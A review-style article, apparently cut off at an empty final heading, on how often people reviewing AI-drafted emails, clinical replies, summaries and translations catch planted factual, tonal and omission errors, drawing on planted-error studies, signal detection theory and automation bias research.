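# Whether people catch factual and tonal errors in AI-drafted text they review

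## What reviewing a draft involves

AI assistants in email programs and office software draft messages that go out under a person's name. In draft review, that person reads the draft and decides whether to send, edit or discard it. This is often the last check before the message reaches its recipient. To measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, researchers mainly plant known mistakes in a text and count how many remain after review. Few of these experiments use ordinary business email, so most of the evidence comes from related kinds of text, such as medical messages, cover letters, proposals and translations.

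An invented email shows what the reader has to deal with. A supplier has already postponed an order once, and the customer has written to complain. In the thread the two sides then agree on delivery on 14 May, a price of 4,800 euros and a 30-day cancellation right. An employee of the supplier asks an assistant for a reply that confirms the terms, and gets this:

> Hi there! Oops, sorry about the mix-up with the dates, these things happen! We guarantee that your order will arrive on 15 May, at the agreed price of 4,800 euros. Let us know if you need anything else.

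The draft contains four errors. The date is wrong by a day, which is a factual error. The cancellation right is missing, which is an omission, meaning the draft leaves out something the recipient needs. The other two are tonal errors, meaning the warmth, formality, certainty or voice of the wording does not suit the sender, the recipient or the occasion. "We guarantee" is too certain, and the apology is too breezy for a customer who has already waited once. The guarantee is a mixed case because it also adds a promise that nobody made in the thread. The price is correct, but a careless reviewer could introduce a fifth error by changing it.

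### The steps of review

Psychologists who study writing divided revision into steps long before AI drafts existed. In *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, Becker describes a 1983 model by Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia with three steps. The writer compares the text with what they meant to write, diagnoses what is wrong, and changes the text to fix it. Later models by Linda Flower, John Hayes and their colleagues gave more weight to reading as the way writers discover problems.

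A person reviewing an AI draft does much the same as a writer revising their own work, except that the writer can compare the text with what they meant to say. The employee didn't write this reply and may have no intended version in mind, so they have to check it against the thread instead.

Reviewing an email draft involves six steps: read the draft, compare it with a source, notice a discrepancy, judge whether it matters, correct it, and send. The wrong date tests the comparison step, because "15 May" is wrong only in that the two sides agreed on a different date. The missing cancellation right also tests this step, but it is harder to catch. A reader can check every statement in the draft against the thread and still miss it, because the draft doesn't mention it. To find the omission, the reader has to look for each agreed term in the draft.

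"We guarantee" mostly tests judgement. The reader probably notices the words, but has to decide whether a supplier that has already failed once should promise anything. The breezy apology tests judgement and then correction, because a reader who thinks "Oops" is too casual still has to find better words, and tone, unlike a date, has no single right answer.

People can read a faulty passage without noticing the fault. In *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, 90 college students read passages with planted contradictions. They spent longer on the conflicting sentences and looked back at them more often, but they differed widely in how well they detected the inconsistencies.

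People can also miss errors they know how to correct. Hacker and colleagues (1994), in *Text Revision*, asked people to find errors in a text in one session and to correct the same errors in workbook-style exercises in another. Except with spelling, people needed to know how to correct an error to detect it, but that knowledge was not enough. In a second experiment, some readers also answered questions about the text, and they found nearly twice as many errors of meaning as readers who got no questions. The questions made no difference to how many spelling or grammar errors they found. The employee in the example can certainly change a 15 to a 14, but there may be nothing to draw their attention to the number.

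*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides human oversight of AI into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the person detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention then requires someone with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time and circumstances. The framework is meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, but its first condition also applies to email. Reviewers can't detect some errors, however carefully they read, because they don't have the information they would need to recognize them.

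### Errors that need the source

A reviewer can find two of the four errors in the delivery email, the wrong date and the missing cancellation right, only by comparing the draft with the thread or with their memory of it. The breezy tone of the apology is noticeable from the draft alone, at least to someone who knows that the customer is annoyed. A reviewer can also see that "We guarantee" is strong wording, but has to check the thread to find out whether the supplier had in fact offered a guarantee.

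Translation offers the closest evidence on this point, because a translator can revise a text with or without the original. *Empirical studies of revision* (Mossop, 2007) reviews two relevant studies. In one, Louise Brunette and colleagues had 14 professional translators revise the same texts twice, first against the original and a few days later by reading the translation on its own. Those who translated from English into French missed 727 needed corrections with the original and 890 without it, even though they had already seen the texts once. In the other, Hans Krings had translation students repair machine translations without access to the original. They corrected almost 80% of the errors, but those they left were typically ones that would seriously mislead a reader about the meaning.

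*Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025) reports a much more encouraging result. Four professional translators marked errors in machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese, first without the English source and a week later with it. The researchers judged that 325 of the 333 reported errors (98%) could be identified from the translation alone.

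The texts were short and the translators few, but the more important limit is the type of error. One system had used three different Portuguese words for "wall" in a passage about the Great Wall of China. Another error was a masculine pronoun for "cathedral", a feminine noun in Portuguese. These mistakes clash with the sentences around them, whereas a wrong date like "15 May" does not. The American Translators Association's *Revision and Its Kin* warns of this kind of error, a mistranslation in a well-written text that seems coherent with the rest. The 98% figure is therefore a fair guide for clumsy wording and internal contradictions, but a poor one for a wrong date in a well-written email.

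It is less clear which text a reviewer should read first. Among the nine revisers in *Translation Revision*, those with the highest error detection scores all began with the translation rather than the original. That order suits a wrong date, which is visible in the draft. It seems less suited to omissions, because the missing material isn't there to see, and a sample of nine is too small to settle the question.

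### Detection, correction and escape

Four rates measure how well review works. The detection rate is the share of errors that reviewers notice, and the miss rate is the share they miss. The correction rate is the share of errors that reviewers remove before the text goes out. The escape rate is the share of sent messages that still contain an error.

Detection and correction rates are measured per error, while the escape rate is measured per message. Suppose the employee fixes the date, restores the cancellation right and rewrites the apology, but overlooks "we guarantee". The detection and correction rates are both 75%, but the message still counts as an escape. The escape rate also depends on how often the assistant makes errors. If a reviewer misses 60% of faulty drafts, 6% of all messages go out with an error when 10% of drafts are faulty, but only 0.6% do when 1% of drafts are faulty.

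People reviewing a draft sometimes leave errors they have noticed, and sometimes remove errors they haven't. Becker recounts an experiment from 1986 in which Flower and colleagues asked people to turn a coach's letter to a colleague into a handout for new students. The letter contained planted problems. Expert writers detected only 58% of them, yet 91% were gone from the finished handouts. The researchers' explanation was that the experts stopped searching once they had found a large problem, or so many problems that rewriting the whole text was quicker, and the rewriting removed problems they had never spotted. A reviewer who changes only one word before sending a draft doesn't remove unnoticed problems in this way.

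Editing can also add errors. When the translators in Brunette's study worked without the original, the English-to-French group corrected 81 errors and introduced 89 new ones.

Nobody can calculate these rates from ordinary outgoing mail, because nobody knows how many errors reviewers missed. In a planted-error experiment, researchers put known errors into a text they know to be correct and give it to people to review. They then count what the participants flagged, what they changed and which errors remained at the end. For the delivery email, they would change 14 May to 15 May in a correct reply, give it to a few hundred people along with the thread, and see how many sent the wrong date. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones that assistants make, and people who know they are in a study of errors may look harder than they do at work.

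Such an experiment also needs drafts without errors. Otherwise, a participant could score 100% by flagging every draft, without telling good drafts from bad ones. Participants who work out that every draft contains an error will also keep looking until they find one, and few people read their own outgoing mail that way.

### Reluctant reviewers and reviewers who cannot see the error

Researchers who have both faulty and sound drafts can apply signal detection theory, which measures how well someone distinguishes a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI output for inaccurate or unfair results. A hypothetical set of 100 drafts, ten of them faulty, shows how it works.

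| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Sound drafts | 3 | 87 | 90 |

The reviewer flags 4 of the 10 faulty drafts, a hit rate of 40%, and 3 of the 90 sound drafts, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. If the reviewer then fixes the 4 faulty drafts they flagged, introduces no new errors and sends all 100 messages, 6 still contain errors, an escape rate of 6%.

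The theory assumes that every draft arouses some amount of suspicion, that faulty drafts arouse more of it on average, and that the reviewer flags a draft once suspicion passes a personal threshold. Within each group, suspicion varies along a bell curve. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. To calculate it, one converts each rate into its position on the standard bell curve (its z-score) and subtracts:

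d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.033) = −0.25 − (−1.83) ≈ 1.6

A d′ of zero would mean that the reviewer cannot tell faulty drafts from sound ones at all. At 1.6, this reviewer can tell them apart fairly well. They still missed six of the ten faulty drafts because their threshold lies 1.83 standard deviations above the average sound draft, so they flag a draft only when they strongly suspect an error. If they moved the threshold to the midpoint between the two curves, they would flag about 8 of the 10 faulty drafts without getting any better at telling the two kinds apart, but they would also flag about 19 of the 90 sound ones. Many people with a busy inbox would not accept that many false alarms to catch four more faulty drafts.

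Suppose a second reviewer also catches 4 of the 10 flawed drafts but flags 36 of the 90 sound ones. The detection rate and the false alarm rate are then both 40%, so d′ is zero. This reviewer is flagging at random, and changing the threshold won't help. While the first reviewer needs a reason to flag drafts on weaker evidence, this one needs something that makes the error visible, which for a wrong delivery date is the thread.

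Sensitivity therefore depends on the situation as much as on the person. With the thread closed, the employee's d′ for wrong dates is close to zero, even if it is high for breezy apologies. Averaging the two into a single figure for "errors" would misrepresent both. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2024) reports two online experiments in which people validated information that an AI system had extracted, a task similar to checking a date against a thread. Changing what participants saw beforehand or the design of the information during the task significantly affected how well they detected errors.

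A hit rate can overstate how often people find the error if they only have to mark a draft as good or bad. Someone who rejects the delivery email because they wrongly doubt the price still scores a hit. Experiments that ask people to point to the error don't count that response as a hit.

### Automation bias

Reviewers may also miss an error because they rely on the machine's output instead of checking it themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, and the term appears in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment with a simulated engine fire. When an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down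 the engine that was not burning, 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable awareness of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

Automation bias takes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong prompt from the machine, as when the employee sends "15 May" even though the thread is one click away. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when the employee does not think of the cancellation right because the draft does not mention it. An omission error, in the aviation sense used here, is the person's lapse rather than the gap in the draft, although in the delivery email the gap leads to the lapse. Jovchevski and colleagues stress that both forms require contrary evidence to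 have been within reach. An employee who sends the wrong date without access to the thread has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both forms. Eighty students did a simulated flight task with 100 events that required a response, and half of the students had an automated aid. The aid gave correct prompts on 88 events, no prompt on six and wrong instructions on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events for which the aid gave no prompt.

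Over all 100 events, students who had the aid gave more correct responses than those who didn't, 88.7 against 83.7, because it helped them on the many occasions when it was right. A study of only the faulty events would have made the aid look harmful. The students who had it also underestimated it, guessing that it notified them of about 81% of events when it notified them of 94%. They therefore showed automation bias without over-trust, the belief that a system errs less often than it does, so the two are distinct.

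## How often reviewers find planted factual errors and omissions

The experiment closest to email review used replies to messages that patients send their doctors through online portals. AI now drafts some of these replies at American clinics. Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area and gave them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained an error. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error, and only one physician fixed all four.

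Two of the errors were factual. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them as a typo in a medicine's name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were omissions of an urgent warning the patient needed. One patient message contained signs of a possible blood clot. The other concerned a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the draft gave general information about stomach viruses. Only five physicians caught this error. The average implies that about seven caught each of the other three, including the typo in the medicine's name, which was visible in the draft.

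The researchers counted an error as missed if it was still in the reply the physician sent. That would include any errors a physician noticed but left alone, so the remaining third is the share corrected, and the share noticed may have been somewhat higher. However, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

Of the same 20 physicians, 19 agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy, 15 that they were safe to use and 14 that they were accurate. Because only one physician had fixed every error, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent a patient at least one faulty reply. Their favorable opinion had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, but it didn't show whether their own replies were free of errors.

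### Studies with higher rates

Reviewers did much better in other studies. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians edited AI drafts of discharge notes, which record a patient's treatment and follow-up plan. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one invented statement, about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced one did not.

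That is a correction rate of 83%, but it comes from one error and six people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to almost 100%. The physicians also had an advantage that few people reviewing an email have. They had finished writing notes on the same 50 patients without AI an hour before they saw the drafts, so they knew what they would have written.

The physicians' editing removed the worst mistake in the drafts, but three other physicians, who did not know which version they were reading, rated the edited notes slightly lower than the untouched drafts for correctness (4.38 against 4.45 on a five-point scale) and completeness (4.23 against 4.34). The edited notes were more concise.

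A larger study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), examined 217 notes that physicians had dictated using speech-recognition software. When the notes came out of the software, 138 (63.6%) contained at least one error that could affect a patient's care. By the time the physicians had signed them, 17 (7.8%) did. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in clinical record-keeping, cites these percentages as a reduction in clinically significant errors through human review, but they measure the share of notes with at least one such error.

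Two groups reviewed the notes in turn, and the first removed most of the significant errors. Professional transcriptionists, who work with the recording, reduced the number of notes with a significant error from 138 to 32. The physicians who had dictated the notes then read them and reduced that number to 17. The total number of significant errors fell from 468 to 41 after the transcriptionists' review, a drop of 91%, and to 21 after the physicians' review, a further drop of 49%.

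The 49% figure is the better guide to draft review, since signing off a dictated note is roughly like an employee approving an email draft. It may slightly understate how well physicians catch errors, because they saw only the errors that professionals had already missed. But some physicians seem hardly to have read the notes. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word mattered clinically.

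Detection rates are also high in proofreading. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Gertz and colleagues in which radiologists searched 200 radiology reports for planted errors. None of the reports were AI drafts. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists (fully qualified specialists) and residents (doctors still in training) found 80.0%, and the language model GPT-4 found 82.7%.

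In an experiment by Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), two doctors read 569 clinical texts from *MEDEC*, a collection in which about half the texts contain one planted error. The texts were not AI drafts. The doctors decided whether each text contained an error and, if so, pointed to the sentence. One doctor was right about whether there was an error in 80% of the texts, and the other in 72%.

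*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary draft review because the summaries it tested contained no planted errors or omissions. Three clinicians read AI summaries of medical documents alongside the originals, highlighted anything important that the summary had left out, and edited the text. In the 38 reviews without automated warnings, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average and removed or rewrote 47% of the invented sentences. Two of the clinicians found 70% and 63% of the omissions, but the third found only 20%.

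### What accounts for the spread

| Study | Text and reviewers | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | AI replies to patients, 20 physicians | Edit and send | 33% of planted errors corrected |
| Zhou and colleagues, second stage | Dictated notes, the physicians who dictated them | Routine sign-off | 49% of remaining significant errors removed |
| Bedi and colleagues | AI summaries, 3 clinicians | Mark omissions and edit | 50% of omissions found, 47% of invented sentences removed or rewritten |
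| Ben Abacha and colleagues | Clinical texts, 2 doctors | Find the error, if any | Right verdict on 72% and 80% of texts |
| Gertz and colleagues | Radiology reports, radiologists | Find the errors | 80% to 89% of planted errors found |
| Song and colleagues | AI discharge notes, 6 physicians | Edit | The one invented statement removed from 5 of 6 notes |
| Zhou and colleagues, first stage | Dictated notes, transcriptionists | Correct the text | 91% of significant errors removed |

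Reviewers found a larger share of the errors when finding errors was more of their task, except with the discharge notes, which contained a single error. The radiologists, the two doctors and the transcriptionists had little to do besides look for errors. Biro's physicians were answering patients and checked the drafts as part of that work.

Signal detection theory suggests how much this alone could matter. The first of the two doctors in the *MEDEC* experiment flagged about 81% of the faulty texts. Given the 80% of verdicts that were right overall, this doctor must also have flagged roughly 22% of the sound ones. That gives

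d′ = z(0.81) − z(0.22) ≈ 0.88 − (−0.77) ≈ 1.65

The reviewer in the earlier hypothetical set of 100 drafts had almost the same sensitivity, 1.6, but caught only 40% of the faulty drafts because they flagged just 3% of the sound ones. One person can therefore catch twice as many errors as another who is equally good at telling faulty text from sound text, if the first is looking for errors and the second wants to get through the inbox. The miss rate alone doesn't show whether Biro's physicians were similarly reluctant to intervene or didn't see the errors. We would also need to know how often they changed sound drafts for no good reason.

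The verdicts also make the doctors look slightly better at finding errors than they were. The first doctor flagged 83% of the texts that recommended a wrong next step in a patient's care but identified the faulty sentence in only 60% of them. In the other flagged texts, the doctor pointed to the wrong sentence.

Having the source also matters, as the transcriptionists with their recordings show most clearly, but it is not enough. Bedi's clinicians had the original document beside the summary and spent an average of 11 minutes on each review, yet they still missed half the omissions. Their documents were long, averaging 52 sentences in one collection and 115 in the other. The physicians in Biro's experiment also had the patient messages, and the evidence for diabetic ketoacidosis was in the message itself, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain that miss.

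Knowledge of the subject seems to help, though less than one might expect. Senior radiologists beat their junior colleagues by nine percentage points, and the least experienced emergency physician was the one who left the splint in. In *MEDEC*, the two doctors flagged 73% and 43% of the texts that named the wrong bacterium or other cause of an infection. The gap may reflect differences in what they knew, but the whole test set had only 18 such texts. Primary care physicians can be expected to know the signs of a blood clot, yet most of them failed to apply that knowledge when the draft already contained an answer.

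In *MEDEC*, contradictions within the text gave reviewers no consistent advantage in finding errors, though the comparison is rough. In one part of the collection, taken from real hospital notes, every planted error had to contradict at least two other passages in the same note. The other part came from medical exam questions, with a wrong answer written into the case description. The second doctor was right more often on the hospital notes (77% of verdicts against 69%), but the first was right less often (76% against 81%).

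Finally, reviewers may leave an error in place because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A physician can correct the mistyped medicine in a second but has to rewrite the ketoacidosis reply from scratch. This may partly explain why the ketoacidosis reply had the fewest corrections, although the difference between five physicians and seven could easily be due to chance.

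### Why omissions are harder to check

A reader can check a wrong date because it appears in the draft. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no text to inspect. To find one, such as the missing cancellation right in the delivery email, the reader has to start from the source and check whether its contents appear in the draft.

AI reviewers have trouble noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through a range of AI systems. Together the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one complete and the other with a single planted flaw, and recorded how often the judges scored the flawed note lower.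 Guessing would achieve this half the time. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design, when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact.

The evidence for people is thinner and doesn't clearly point the same way. Fox and colleagues note that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and conclude that the gap is specific to machine judges rather than common to all review. Two errors of each kind are little evidence for that conclusion. The omission was also unusual. The draft left out a warning, but the patient's message described the alarming symptoms, so a doctor who read it attentively might have thought of the emergency before looking at the draft. A missing cancellation right may well be easier to overlook, because nothing in a supplier's email thread is as alarming as a sick child's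 symptoms.

Bedi's clinicians also did about equally well on both kinds of error, finding 50% of omissions and removing or rewriting 47% of invented sentences. But the first figure counts what the clinicians highlighted, while the second counts what they changed. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch, which removes faulty sentences whether or not anyone has noticed them. The clinicians had also been told to look for missing material, and people probably check the source for material missing from the draft only when told to. An employee who skims a draft before sending it has no such instruction.

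Omissions are also harder to agree on than wrong dates, because a summary has to leave things out and people differ over which things. Clinicians in Bedi's study highlighted an average of 33 source sentences per review, but only 15% of these were omissions according to the study's AI-generated answer key. Errors in the key may explain part of this, but two clinicians who independently marked omissions in another set of documents didn't fully agree with each other either.

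Current AI drafts contain more omissions than false statements, so more omissions will get past reviewers even if they catch both at the same rate. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* includes a 2026 evaluation of 100 clinical summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which two contained an invention and 25 contained an omission. If reviewers missed two-thirds of both, as the physicians in Biro's study did, about 17 summaries would still contain an omission after review and one or two would still contain an invention.

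Users notice some omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient records, and they reported missing information more often than invented information. These comments cannot be used to calculate a detection rate because they exclude any errors or omissions the physicians overlooked.

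Fox and colleagues found a partial remedy for machines. They had the AI system list the facts in the consultation transcript and then look for each one in the note, so that it answered a series of specific questions instead of the open question "is anything missing?" The better of two versions flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. The method failed when the missing fact also appeared under another heading in the note. A person could do the same with the delivery email by writing down "date, price, cancellation" before opening the draft. This seems sensible and resembles the questions that helped readers in Hacker's experiment, but the machine results are not proof that it works for people.

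### How well planted errors stand in for real ones

Twenty physicians are a small sample. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 41% to 85%. The sample of four errors is even smaller, and recruiting more physicians would not enlarge it. The result depends heavily on which four errors the researchers chose, and another set could have produced a miss rate of 40% or 90%.

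The errors in these experiments are also more frequent than serious errors in practice. In Biro's experiment 22% of the drafts were faulty, and in *MEDEC* about half of the texts were. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, report a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. People tend to miss rare things more often, so the miss rate for dangerous drafts in a real inbox could be higher than 66.6%. But 22% is a plausible share for errors of every severity, including minor ones, given that a quarter of the Gemini summaries left something out.

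Reviewers also have an advantage in real inboxes, where they can ignore a draft altogether. In several American health systems that Hu and colleagues cover, clinicians used only 12% to 36% of the drafts that AI prepared for them, and presumably many of the bad drafts were among those they ignored.

Planted errors can be too easy to find. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers to test AI reviewers. Human raters judged 50 of these contradictions and found that 34% did not fit coherently with the sentences around them, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reader may notice that such a passage reads oddly without understanding what is wrong with it, so a detection rate based on errors like these would overstate how often readers catch a wrong date in a smooth sentence.

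Planted errors can also be less serious than the researchers intended. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged the errors in radiology reports without knowing how many had been planted. They did this accurately, logging only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, and steadily more as the number planted rose. Every planted error was meant to matter clinically, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. Reviewers who leave an error like that in the text may have made a reasonable decision that the researchers count as a miss. This objection hardly applies to the blood clot or the ketoacidosis in Biro's experiment. It applies more to the mistyped medicine, depending on whether a patient would still have recognised the name.

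The mistyped name raises a further doubt because it looks more like a human typing error than a typical language model mistake. Biro and colleagues call for research into the kinds of errors these models are likely to make. Omissions are also hard to imitate. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained in some other form or the note no longer read naturally. Experiments that use only clean, complete omissions therefore leave out a common kind, in which the draft refers to something without properly stating it.

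Using errors that AI made on its own avoids these problems, but someone has to find them all before the experiment can begin, and even people who look for errors full-time miss some. In Zhou's study, two annotators independently checked notes against a careful transcript of the recording. Each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, although most of the errors that only one found were minor. That is close to the junior radiologists' miss rate, and it suggests that even a very thorough reader working alone will often miss a fifth of the errors. Studies of natural errors can therefore overstate detection rates, because they don't count the errors that nobody found.

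Nearly all the reviewers in these studies were clinicians. Similar experiments with lawyers, journalists or office staff would be more useful for judging how well people review email, but they are scarce. An office worker checking a delivery date against an email thread has an easier task than a physician recognising a blood clot from a description, but probably also less fear of getting it wrong. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

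### The comparison with human writing

The miss rate of two-thirds doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without AI. To show that, Biro and colleagues would have needed a second group who wrote their own replies, and ideally a third who reviewed drafts by a colleague. A physician who overlooks the signs of ketoacidosis in a patient's message when reviewing a draft might also overlook them when writing the reply from scratch.

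When researchers have compared AI drafts with human writing, the human writing has often had faults too. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 AI drafts, then checked the notes that the six physicians had written for the same cases without AI. The same item was missing from 21 of the 36 corresponding notes (58%). The researchers take this to suggest that the items were not very important. That is plausible, but people and AI may also overlook the same things, in which case a human reviewer would have trouble catching these omissions.

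In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of patient records and found 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by other clinicians. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one material respect. This is a strict standard, because a good note can leave out much of what was said. O'Kane and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that AI is less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to invent it.

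Experts also miss errors when they carefully review human writing. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* used two AI models to check recently published cancer treatment guidelines. The models flagged a median of 16.5 formal errors per document, along with more serious problems such as mathematically invalid scoring formulas, all of which human reviewers had missed.

*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) had people answer emails on a phone after reading a short briefing on what the reply should contain. They wrote without AI, with AI that drafted the whole message, or with AI that helped sentence by sentence. The share of replies that left out key points from the briefing was 10% higher with sentence-by-sentence help than without AI, and 5% higher than with whole-message drafts. Whole-message drafts therefore also led to more omissions than writing without AI.

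On the same task, people who had AI help and a written list of what to include left out more than people who had only the list. The researchers suspect that people with AI help settle for faster, less thorough work or check the result less closely. The participants were paid to take part online and had reason to finish quickly, so the difference may be smaller among people who have to live with the consequences of what they send.

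## Noticing an error and still sending it

When a wrong delivery date reaches a customer, the employee who sent it either didn't read that part of the draft, read it without noticing the error, or noticed the error and sent the message anyway. A researcher who sees only the sent message can't tell which happened, but the difference matters for preventing similar mistakes. Putting the thread beside the draft may help someone who read the date without noticing the error, but it won't help someone who never read the date or who noticed the error and couldn't be bothered to change it.

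People can know that AI makes mistakes without noticing a particular one. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness of such mistakes. Many respondents said they check AI output, for example against other online sources, but the study did not observe them doing so.

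### Counting the unedited replies

Biro's experiment, in which 20 physicians edited AI replies to patients, allows a rough estimate of how many people change a faulty draft without fixing it. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. That is 7 to 9 of the 20. Everyone who sent a faulty draft unedited left the error in, so the others among those 13 to 15 must have changed something without fixing it:

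- at least 13 − 9 = 4 physicians
- at most 15 − 7 = 8 physicians

Between 11 and 13 physicians edited each faulty draft, so the error survived in somewhere between 36% (4 of 11) and 62% (8 of 13) of the edited replies. The totals for all four drafts narrow this range. Physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average, so about 53 of their 80 replies to these patients still contained one. Between 30 and 34 of the 80 were sent unedited, which leaves 19 to 23 that were edited but still contained the original error, or a little over 40% of all edited replies. Edited replies were safer than unedited ones, which always contained the error, but the error survived editing too often to treat an edit as evidence that the physician had checked the draft.

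It is harder to tell which physicians noticed the errors. Physicians who edited a reply must have looked at some of it, but they may have skipped the faulty part. Those who sent it unedited may have skipped all of it, or read every word and found nothing to object to. Some may have noticed the problem and done too little about it, for instance by adding that the parents should call if the child got worse. The comparison by Fox and colleagues therefore measures how often physicians corrected omissions and factual errors, and detection rates could still differ between the two.

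### Edited but not checked

People edit drafts for many reasons besides accuracy. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* sorts clinicians' edits to AI-written notes into five themes. Clinicians changed facts such as names, dosages and test details. They also turned long paragraphs into bullet lists, moved a patient's surgical history to another section and merged duplicate passages. People also edit a draft to make it sound more like them. An employee might replace "Hi there!" with the customer's name in a delivery email but still send the wrong delivery date.

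Even heavy editing doesn't guarantee a thorough check. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners wrote audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. They sometimes started from scratch, sometimes from a weak AI draft and sometimes from a better one. By the researchers' measure, they contributed 33% of the final description when editing a weak draft and 7% when editing a better one.

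Both drafts for a cooking video left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Five of the eight people with the better draft added the instruction, but only one of the six with the weak draft did. Of the 16 who wrote from scratch, 14 included it. The researchers suggest that people who have a lot to repair can overlook even an obvious omission. The groups of six and eight are so small that the difference between the two drafts could be due to chance.

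The better drafts also had errors, but subtler ones. In a draft for an origami video, one step gave the angle of a turn as 45 degrees. The correct angle was 90 degrees, as anyone could see on screen, but only one of 13 editors fixed the number. Another gave the wrong location for a circle in a diagram of a neuron, and two of 15 editors revised the sentence. One editor also introduced a doubtful detail by changing "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only a red sauce.

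Translation research can separate these outcomes because annotators compare the machine's text with the edited version passage by passage. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, studied French machine translations of English abstracts about language technology. Researchers in that field edited the translations, as did a group of translators, linguists and students. The study encouraged the researchers to work on their own papers, and many presumably did. The counts cover texts that both groups edited.

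| Outcome | Language-technology researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error left untouched | 68 | 131 |
| Machine error changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Correct text made wrong | 33 | 26 |

The researchers left 98 machine errors in their final texts, 30 of which (31%) they had reworded. The translators left 164 and had reworded 33 (20%). In these cases the editor probably noticed a problem but didn't find the right wording. An experiment that checks only whether the error is gone would not distinguish these attempts from errors that nobody saw. Knowing the subject seems to have helped, since the researchers left about half as many errors untouched, but they also spoiled slightly more text that had been correct.

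### The cover-letter experiment

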